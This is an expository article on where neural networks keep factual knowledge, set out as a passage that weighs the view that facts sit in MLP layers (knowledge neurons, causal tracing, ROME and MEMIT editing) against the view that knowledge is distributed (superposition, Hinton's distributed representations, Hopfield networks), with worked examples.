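# Delocalised knowledge in neural networks: from memorised patterns to connected world models

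## What it means to ask where a network keeps its knowledge

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on one example after another, measuring the error of each output, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. After training, it can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although nobody typed a table of capitals into it. Training changes only the weights, so the fact must be in them in some form.

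Researchers disagree about where neural networks keep their knowledge and in what form. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, sort the research under two hypotheses: that knowledge is held in separate regions of the network, such as particular layers, or that it is held in the connections between regions, so that no region holds a fact alone. A similar division is older than language models. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, uses "local representation" to mean that a single neuron stands for a single concept, and observes that some neurons fit this description but many do not. The rival idea, associated with Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland, is that a pattern over many units represents each concept. Knowledge is delocalised when many parts of a network hold it jointly. How much of a network's knowledge is delocalised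 depends a good deal on what counts as a part of the network and what counts as holding knowledge.

### One sentence, layer by layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each token position. Every later part of the network adds to this total.

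The stream passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head carries information between positions. For example, at the last token, "is", a head can read the vector at "France" and add a transformed copy of it to the stream. The MLP works on every position separately and, as *Attention Satisfies* (2023) points out, captures no interaction between tokens. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights to produce thousands of numbers, passes each of these through a function that suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and the value of a neuron on a given input is its activation. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations are computed anew each time.

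For the stream r at one position, the arithmetic of a layer is:

r_mid = r_in + (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_H)

r_out = r_mid + m

Here h₁ to h_H are the outputs of the layer's H attention heads, and m is the output of the MLP layer, which takes r_mid as its input. No component overwrites the stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel, because contributions add up and so the output of any component can influence any later component, not only the next one. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with one direction for each token in its vocabulary, and the best match gets the highest probability.

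Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads, recalls capital cities. They put 15 countries into 15 phrasings to make 225 prompts. After each layer, they translated the residual stream at the final position into words, as if the network stopped there. Counting layers from 0, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital's name overtook it at layer 10. Two heads, one in each of those layers, helped the answer most. Both drew mainly on the country's position and copied the country's name to the end of the sentence. The head in layer 9 also produced some correct capitals by itself.

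The MLP layer at layer 10 did most of the conversion from country to capital. This was not visible from simple inspection, because the layer's output, translated into words on its own, pointed to neither the country nor the capital. Lv and colleagues used a regression to remove the part of the output that only amplified or damped the layer's inputs. Within the plane of the two words' directions, the remainder pointed almost exactly from country to capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. The figure for the whole output was only 0.361, so the close match depends on the regression. GPT-2 small is also a weak model by present standards. In one comparison it gave the right capital a probability of 5.53%, which rose to 25.93% when the researchers blocked a damping effect in its last layer.

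Even with such a detailed trace, it is hard to say where "Paris" was stored. It could have been in the weights of the layer-9 head, those of the layer-10 MLP, or both. *Attention Satisfies*, drawing on earlier work, gives the steps in a different order for the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays". MLP layers retrieve "basketball" at the position of the player's name, then attention heads carry it to the end of the prompt. The two accounts differ on whether the lookup comes before or after the move, but in both, MLP layers do the lookup. Recent theory still gives MLP layers this role. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer whose MLP layer contains the facts by construction. The paper assumes this for the sake of the mathematics, but it also reports that MLP layers from ordinary training behave similarly on its task.

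### Reading, intervening and editing

Suppose a researcher claims that a network's knowledge of France's capital is localised in the MLP at layer 10. This could mean that one can read the fact from that layer, that interfering with the layer changes the answer, or that rewriting its weights changes the stored fact. A survey of knowledge localisation from August 2026 separates these meanings and argues that much of the disagreement in the field comes from conflating them. The survey is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its scheme is best treated as a useful way to sort evidence.

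To test whether a fact is readable, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the fact from the activations of a few units. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those units, but it may also be present elsewhere, and the network may not use it where the probe found it. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a hypothetical layer with one neuron for red circles, another for red squares, another for blue circles, and so on for every pairing of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would easily succeed by adding up the neurons for red shapes, even though the layer has no separate feature for red.

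Researchers can go further by intervening on the network. In an ablation, the researcher switches a component off and records what the network can no longer do. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two prompts, say one about France and one about Italy, and copies a component's values from one run into the other to see whether the answer changes to match. The two tests can disagree. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that patching a set of attention heads can change a response even when ablating them leaves the relevant difference intact, because other components preserve it. If restoring a few heads' old values brings back an answer, that does not prove those heads could produce it alone, because the rest of the network stays active. Ablating almost any component does some damage, so Li and Subramani also remove a random set of components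 of the same number and kind, and count only the difference between the two effects.

Editing changes a model's weights, whereas probing and patching work with its activations. If a researcher adjusts the weights of one MLP layer and the model then names Lyon as the capital of France, this shows that the fact can be edited at that layer, but not that it was stored there. The edit may override a fact stored elsewhere, just as a correction slip at the front of a book changes what readers believe without changing the mistaken page.

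### Spread is one thing, sharing another

Spread is the number of components that hold a given item of knowledge, and sharing is the number of items that depend on a given component. Knowledge can be spread without its components being shared. A telephone number, for example, might occupy two hundred neurons that do nothing else. Knowledge can also be localised in a shared component, as the capital of France would be if it passed through one MLP layer on which thousands of other facts also rely.

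Researchers have found examples of both. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes switching off attention heads one at a time in models that take pictures as well as text. Many heads together carried the information from image to text, rather than a single specialised one. As an example of sharing, *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

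How widely a network's parts appear to be shared depends heavily on the size of those parts. Li and Subramani showed this in five open models with two to four billion weights, on six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task they searched for a circuit, a set of components that together perform the task. They searched once using whole attention heads and MLP layers as the units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once using single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). They kept the top-scoring tenth of the units for each example, then formed each task's circuit from the units that recurred in at least half of its examples.

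With the large units, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. The same models therefore appear to share their large units thoroughly across tasks while using neurons that are fairly specific to each task. Neither scale gives a satisfying picture, because the large units barely distinguish one task from another and the neurons hardly recurred across examples of the same task. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6% of the large units that mattered for an example, but only 3.9% of the neurons.

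These figures come from one of two scoring methods that Li and Subramani tried. The other method showed the same contrast between scales but often selected different components. On an index where 1 means identical sets, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP layers for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks under a single method overlapped by 0.56. The number of components a task uses means little unless the unit and the method are also given.

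### Counting components

One common way to put a number on spread is the participation ratio. Let a be a list of effects, where aᵢ is the effect of component i on the answer, for instance the fall in the score for "Paris" when a researcher ablates that component. Then:

PR(a) = (Σ aᵢ²)² / Σ aᵢ⁴

The ratio behaves like a count of the components that matter. For the effects (1, 0, 0, 0), both sums are 1, so the ratio is 1. For (½, ½, ½, ½), the squares add up to 1 and the fourth powers to ¼, so the ratio is 4. Uneven effects fall in between. For example, (1, ½, 0, 0) gives about 1.5. Multiplying all the effects by the same number doesn't change the ratio.

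The participation ratio depends on the choice of axes. The point (½, ½, ½, ½) in four-dimensional space has a participation ratio of 4. If we rotate the axes so that the first runs along (½, ½, ½, ½) and the others along (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½), the same point has coordinates (1, 0, 0, 0) and a participation ratio of 1.

Rotating coordinates in this way makes sense only for some kinds of coordinates. It makes little sense for a list of attention heads, because half of one head plus half of another is not a component that anyone built. It can make sense for a vector of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can apply a linear transformation to a model's word vectors, undo it in the next set of weights, and have an identical model with different coordinates. In an MLP layer, however, a non-linear function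 acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons' axes a special status that the paper calls a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function, so its axes should be arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that in practice they are not quite arbitrary, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its steps separately for every coordinate.

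The word "delocalised" is best established in this kind of mathematics. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and random matrix theory calls an eigenvector delocalised when its mass is spread across most or all of its entries. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) applied this idea to the weight matrices of image-recognition networks and took a departure from delocalisation as a sign that training had imposed structure. Their version of the participation ratio is the fourth root of the one above. Their measurements describe the structure of the matrices, and an eigenvector is not in general an item of knowledge.

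Researchers usually describe knowledge and concepts in a network as "distributed", a word that Olah says covers two separate ideas. One is composition, in which several independent features combine to describe a thing, as a neuron for "green" and a neuron for "square" together describe a green square. The other is superposition. He also mentions a code that looks distributed only because someone has rotated the axes, as in the four-component example, but he sets this case aside as trivial.

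### More features than neurons

Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a colour or the name of a city, and a direction is a fixed pattern of values across many neurons.

Three features can fit into two neurons in this way. Each feature is represented by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the two neurons take the coordinates of the first arrow. We read the features back by taking the dot product of those values with each arrow. This gives 1 for the first feature and −½ for each of the others, and a function that turns negative numbers into zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When two features are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and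 −1, so both come back at half strength. The scheme works well as long as features seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn, through ordinary training, to represent more features than they have internal dimensions. They trained a network to reproduce artificial inputs that had more features than the network had dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the network kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them at overlapping angles, which caused some interference. It never did this without the function that removes negative values. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

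If it does carry over, we can't say where a network keeps something until we choose whether to locate it by neuron or by direction. In the three-arrow example, a typical feature is spread across both neurons and each neuron is shared by several features, although each feature has exactly one direction. A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition, which requires more features than neurons. For example, if two features each align with one of two neurons, turning both arrows by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but there are still only two features to store in two neurons.

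### Memorised, generalised, connected

How a network stores knowledge is a separate question from what kind of knowledge it is. Wang and colleagues use "memorisation" for a model's remembering and recalling anything from its training data, which covers both a recited poem and a well-understood fact. In the narrower sense that matters for storage, memorisation means producing an answer that depends on having seen that particular example in training.

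Researchers test for memorisation in several ways. The simplest is to give the model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues word for word. This catches copied text, but also passages that anyone could continue, such as the numbers from one to a hundred. A test with random labels avoids this problem, but requires artificial data. If an experimenter shuffles the labels on a set of photographs, no rule connects picture and label, so a network that still gets its training examples right must have stored them individually.

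Counterfactual memorisation is the gain on an example from having trained on it:

memorisation of x = (average score on x when training included x) − (average score on x when training left x out)

If networks trained on a sentence complete it correctly 90% of the time, and networks that never saw it do so 20% of the time, the difference of 70 percentage points is memorisation. If the networks that never saw it manage 88%, training on the sentence contributed almost nothing. This measure comes closest to the definition of memorisation, but it takes a lot of compute because it requires training many networks on different data.

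Generalisation is producing right answers on cases absent from training by using regularities common to many examples. The standard example is adding two numbers that never appeared together in the training data. Facts such as the capital of France are harder to classify. No regularity yields "Paris" from "France", so some training text had to state it. But thousands of texts do, and leaving out any one of them would change almost nothing, so the counterfactual measure would find hardly any memorisation of that text. A model that answers correctly when the question uses wording that was not in its training data is generalising across wordings, but it is not working out the capital from those of other countries.

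A network's knowledge is connected when learning or changing one fact alters its answers to questions that depend on that fact. Suppose an edit makes a network give Lyon as the capital of France. If its knowledge is connected, its answer to which river flows through the French capital should change from the Seine to the Rhône. Saying that a network has a world model, an internal representation whose structure matches that of the domain, is a stronger claim of the same kind.

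Whether knowledge is spread across a network, whether it generalises and whether it is connected to other knowledge are separate questions, and evidence on one does not settle another. A network that recites a poem word for word has memorised it, whether the poem is stored in a few neurons or across every layer. Similarly, correct addition of unfamiliar numbers shows that a network has a general rule, however many attention heads the rule uses. A network can also give the same answer across phrasings without connecting it to related facts. For example, it may answer "Lyon" however a question is worded and still say that the nearby river is the Seine.

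## The view that facts are stored in identifiable places

Many researchers hold that a language model stores its facts in its MLP layers, and that one can find and rewrite a particular fact there. Most of the classic evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from models far smaller than today's. In that work, some researchers located facts in single neurons, while others located them in a band of layers at one word of the sentence.

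### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLP layers account for about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that these layers work as a memory made of pairs of vectors, with a key and a value in each pair. The better an input matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output.

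In an MLP layer, each neuron supplies one pair. The neuron's key kᵢ is the list of weights leading into it, and its value vᵢ is the list of weights leading out. For an input vector x, the layer computes:

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Here f is the function that suppresses negative numbers. In one example from Geva and colleagues, a key responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a", and its value raises the probability that the next word is "while".

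Any MLP layer fits this formula, so we can't tell from the formula what the keys detect. To find out, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and picked ten neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron, they found the 25 openings of training sentences that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and often several. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as openings that end in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, the patterns had more to do with meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

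The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues translated each value into a ranking of possible next words. They then took the opening that most activated the neuron and checked whether the word that followed it was ranked first. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

These results support the idea that neurons detect patterns and make particular words more likely, but they do not show that each fact has its own neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it, so the prediction came from the neurons' combined output. Many of the exceptions involved very common words or very short inputs, and Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store whole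 patterns when those patterns are frequent.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) made the bolder claim that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, using 27,738 facts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their version of BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each.

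They scored every neuron by its contribution to the right answer. Let w̄ be the neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when the researcher sets that activation to w. The score is:

Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

P′ is the slope of P, the rate at which the answer's probability changes as the activation changes. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value. The slope at the normal value alone could understate the neuron's effect, because most of the change in probability may occur at lower activations. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

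A neuron can score highly on one prompt because it responds to grammar or to a particular word. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues worded each fact in several ways, kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the top score on each prompt, and then retained those that recurred in about 70% of the prompts. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. The number is small partly because they adjusted the 70% requirement for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average fell between two and five. The small overlap between the sets is more informative. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different ones.

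Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons only for their high activation, the changes were −1.47% and −1.27%. The knowledge neurons also responded to the fact in ordinary web text. For example, the neurons for Ireland's capital were strongly active on a sentence calling Dublin the country's capital and largest city, but not on one about enjoying Dublin as Ireland's famed city.

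Even so, suppressing the neurons left most of the answer's probability intact, so other parts of the network must also support the fact. To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the values of about four neurons, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding a multiple of the vector for the new one. This made the new answer the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, while editing random neurons never did. They had more success in damaging a whole relation. Erasing the values of 20 neurons linked to birthplaces roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on birthplaces, but raised it by only 1.1% on other relations.

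### Causal tracing

Dai and colleagues looked only at neurons at the position of the blank, so their method could not reveal whether the model had retrieved the fact earlier in the sentence. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched across every layer and every token. Their main subject was GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching and runs the same prompt three times:

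1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its internal vectors. The right answer is "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one vector from the clean run, at one layer and one token. The rest of the computation continues from there without further interference.

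The effect of that vector is the probability it recovers:

effect = P(answer, restored run) − P(answer, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts that the model could state correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. The strong effect in the middle of the network, several words before the answer, was a new finding.

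Meng and colleagues restored either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally did almost nothing, which they took as a sign that the information builds up over several layers.

They also restored an early vector while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. The early vector then lost its effect, so it must have worked through those MLP layers. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no similar change. One exception to the pattern was a prompt about Windows Media Player, where the decisive lookup took place at "Windows" rather than at the last word of the name.

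From these traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add memorised information about it. Attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these layers could hold any fact equally well, so a fact would be stored somewhere in the middle MLP layers, but not necessarily in one fixed layer.

### Writing a fact into a weight matrix

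If a middle MLP layer stores facts about a subject, researchers should be able to write a new fact into it. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. Multiplying W by a key k retrieves the value Wk.

In ROME, the key is the list of activations of all the neurons in a layer when the model reads the last token of the subject's name, whereas in Geva and colleagues' account it is the set of weights leading into one neuron. ROME therefore assigns a fact to a pattern across all the neurons in a single layer.

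Suppose we want the key k\* for the Space Needle to retrieve v\*, a value that makes the model answer "Paris". The matrix currently gives Wk\*, so its output has to change by r = v\* − Wk\*. We need to add a matrix Δ for which Δk\* = r, and we want to disturb W as little as possible. Any part of Δ that acts on directions at right angles to k\* makes the change larger without helping, so the smallest Δ responds only to the part of an input that lies along k\*. The edited matrix is:

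W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so k\*ᵀk\* is the dot product of k\* with itself. If we multiply W′ by k\*, the fraction contributes r and the result is v\*. The added matrix has rank one because all its outputs are multiples of the vector r. For any other key k, the output changes by r × (k\*ᵀk)/(k\*ᵀk\*).

If k\* = (1, 0) and another Seattle landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8), the dot product of the two keys is 0.6, and that of k\* with itself is 1. The edit therefore changes the other landmark's output by 0.6 of the change intended for the Space Needle. The output for a third subject with the key (0, 1) does not change, because that key is at right angles to k\*.

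To limit this spillover, ROME takes into account which keys the layer already uses. Put those keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K. If W is already the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs, the least harmful edit is the one that meets Δk\* = r while making the sum of the squared changes in ΔK as small as possible. The standard method for minimising under a constraint (Lagrange multipliers) gives ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ is a vector still to be determined. Solving for Δ, and choosing Λ so that Δk\* = r, gives:

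W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean. It is large in the directions that the stored keys use heavily, so C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller in those directions. When C is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the simple one.

If the layer holds only the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), then C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75). Its dot product is 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so the spillover disappears. With (0, 1) as a third stored key, some spillover is unavoidable because three keys share two dimensions. The second key's output then moves by about 0.37 of the change and the third's by about −0.29. The squares of these shifts sum to 0.22, compared with 0.36 under the simple formula.

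The stored keys in a real model are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. They computed k\* by averaging the activations over texts in which various random words preceded the subject. They used gradient descent to find v\*, an output vector that made the model name the new object, with a penalty for changing how it completed "Space Needle is a". Because v\* is optimised to produce the new answer, producing that answer is a weak test of the theory. A stronger test is whether the edit also works with other wordings and doesn't affect similar subjects.

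Meng and colleagues tested both on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a collection they built for this test. The first two columns below show the share of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true answer still had the higher probability.

| Method | Edited statement | Other wordings | Neighbouring subjects |
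|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The poor result for knowledge neurons counts against the idea that rewriting a few neurons is enough to replace a fact, at least in this model. ROME did much better by editing a single layer, and its edits carried over to freely generated text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him collaborating with a fellow physician, but the field it described for the physicist Robert Millikan did not change.

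ROME edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions that inference. Meng and colleagues also noted that the edits work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change the answer it gives when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. This was an early sign that an edit does not necessarily change the facts that follow from it.

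### From one fact to thousands

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and later edits damage earlier ones. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it performed well for up to ten edits but deteriorated from 32 onwards. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with MEMIT, which inserts many facts together and spreads each edit over several consecutive layers.

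In GPT-J, the band runs from layer 3 to layer 8. For each edited subject, MEMIT first finds the vector that the residual stream should contain at layer 8. It then works upwards through the band, and each layer supplies about a sixth of the required change. Within each layer, a least-squares fit balances all the new pairs against the old ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not force any new pair to match exactly.

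After MEMIT made 10,000 edits from CounterFact to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer remained more likely in 73.7% of cases, down from 83.5% before editing. ROME scored about 50% on all three tests after the same number of edits. The MEMIT results show that a model can use facts written jointly into six layers, though ordinary training may distribute facts across layers differently.

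### The sports of 1,500 athletes

Writing a fact into a layer does not explain how the model looks up the facts already there. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to trace an existing lookup neuron by neuron. They chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, and studied it in Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights.

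Ablating other parts of the network narrowed the lookup of 1,500 athletes' sports to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. Given the tokens of an athlete's name, these layers produced a direction in the residual stream that indicated the sport, with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. This is strong evidence for localisation at the scale of layers, and it comes from facts the model learned in ordinary training rather than from edits.

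The team could not explain how the five layers did it. They ruled out some simple hypotheses, including one in which the model first combines the tokens of a name into a representation of the athlete in a single step and then looks up the sport. But each hypothesis they rejected had close variants that were harder to test.

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind's team argued that this failure may reflect the task itself. Interpretability researchers usually try to break a computation into intermediate steps that mean something to a person. An image classifier, for example, may detect edges before recognising an object, and edges also help with pictures it has never seen. A pure lookup has no such intermediate steps. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does little to help work out Donovan Mitchell's team. If some general property of the names did help, the network could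 use it to guess unfamiliar athletes' teams, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation.

We can then describe a neuron only by listing its responses to individual cases. One neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and other numbers for other athletes. The next neuron has a different list. Training adjusts the lists until their sum favours the right sport for every name, but the entries in any one list need not follow a pattern. The network may also carry general information that doesn't explain how it finds the sport, such as whether an athlete's first name is George.

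This argument depends on how close the task is to pure lookup, and the team acknowledged that theirs was not a perfect case. The last token of a name gives some clue to the sport, and the name's cultural origin may too. They compared such tasks to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. One could hope to find meaningful intermediate steps for the rule, but not for the exceptions. The argument still allows some kinds of explanation. For instance, the neurons might act as many weak, independent predictors whose outputs add up to the right answer, and researchers could look for that organisation without finding meaning in any single output.

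### What defenders claim now

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) extended the view beyond transformers, where it began, by applying ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. This is possible because ROME requires only a matrix that can be treated as an associative memory.

The claim about individual neurons also has new support. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looked for knowledge neurons in models that handle both images and text. Its method was better than an earlier one at finding neurons that could be used to suppress the target knowledge, but the earlier method did less damage to other knowledge. The editing experiments of 2022 showed the same trade-off. Because of it, showing that a neuron is important to a fact is not enough to show that the neuron belongs to that fact.

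*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends analysing the neurons that Geva and colleagues studied, rather than replacing them with the features of a sparse autoencoder, as is now popular. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. If the original neurons are nearly as easy to interpret, there is less reason to stop looking for knowledge in them. However, a neuron with a clear meaning may play only a small part in recalling any particular fact, so being interpretable does not establish that it stores one.

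Some recent work makes the more modest claim that researchers can access a model's factual answers through a small number of places. Intervening in those places can change what the model says about a person or city, whether or not the facts are stored there.

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) described most earlier research as forensic, because it tries to reconstruct where a trained model stores its facts. They instead started with a list of keys and values and constructed an MLP that stores them, without retraining. This shows that an MLP can store facts, but ordinary training may arrange them differently, and Dugan and colleagues say it is still unclear how language models store facts.

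## The view that knowledge is spread across the whole network

The main alternative to the view that facts are stored in identifiable places is that they are spread across the network, an idea decades older than today's language models. In the early 1980s, psychologists and physicists studied small networks that held many memories in the same connections. On their view, learning the capital of France slightly changes many weights, each of which also helps store other memories, so the fact is not stored in any one place.

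### Patterns over many units

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) set out the theory in the book chapter *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, as they define it, each pattern covers many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. When a pattern is inactive, the network keeps only the connection strengths that can recreate it, not the pattern itself, and each of these connections also helps to store many other patterns.

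Hinton and colleagues expected the brain to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structure, with distributed patterns inside each module. They described this as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Evidence that facts pass through a few MLP layers is compatible with this theory, as long as the facts overlap within those layers.

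Their main argument for overlapping storage was that it produces generalisation without any extra mechanism. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose a network represents each ape by three active units, two shared by all apes and one unique to that ape. The score for "likes onions" is the sum of the active units' weights, which all start at zero. To raise the chimpanzee's score to 1, we add ⅓ to each of its three weights. The gorilla shares two of these units, so its score rises to ⅔, even though the network has received no information about gorillas.

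Now we teach the network that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, and repeat small corrections until the scores for all three trained apes are right. The gorilla's score drops to 2/7. Each shared unit ends with a weight of 1/7 and the chimpanzee's own unit with 5/7, so the taste for onions is now stored mainly as a fact about chimpanzees. In a network with one unit per ape, this training would not affect the gorilla's score unless the designer added a separate process for passing information between similar animals.

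The same arithmetic applies to the simple version of a ROME edit, where changing one key's output also changes the output of any key that overlaps it. ROME's designers tried to limit this spillover, while Hinton and colleagues welcomed it as a source of generalisation. They pointed out that orthogonal patterns, whose dot product is zero, prevent both interference and generalisation. Using many units for each pattern therefore doesn't produce generalisation unless the patterns overlap.

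### What damage does

If memories share many units, losing one unit should slightly weaken many memories instead of erasing one. This is called graceful degradation. Hinton and colleagues illustrated it with a network that linked 20 three-letter words to their meanings. The network had 30 units for letters, 20 in the middle and 30 for features of meaning. They chose the meanings at random, so no rule connected them to the words and the network could only memorise the pairs.

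After long training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing any one of the middle units typically raised the error rate a little for several words. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were the exact meaning of another word.

Hinton and colleagues then added noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. When retrained, the network recovered much faster than it had first learned. Its accuracy also improved on words left out of the retraining, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Every weight helped to encode the retrained words, so retraining tended to remove the noise from all the weights, including those the omitted words depended on. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover in this way, so Hinton and colleagues proposed such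 recovery as a signature of distributed storage.

### Three memories in eight units

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that retrieves a whole memory from part of it, and called such a memory "delocalized". A version with eight units is small enough to work out by hand. Each unit has the value +1 or −1 and connects to all the others. We store three patterns:

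A = (+1, +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1)

B = (+1, +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1)

C = (+1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1)

The patterns are mutually orthogonal. If we multiply any two of them unit by unit and add up the results, we get zero. The weight between units i and j is a sum of three products, one per pattern:

wᵢⱼ = AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ + CᵢCⱼ

Units 1 and 2, for example, agree in A and B and disagree in C, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Every product is either +1 or −1, so each of the network's 28 weights depends on all three patterns. But we cannot recover any pattern from a single weight. If a weight is 1, we know that the two units agree in two of the patterns, but not which two.

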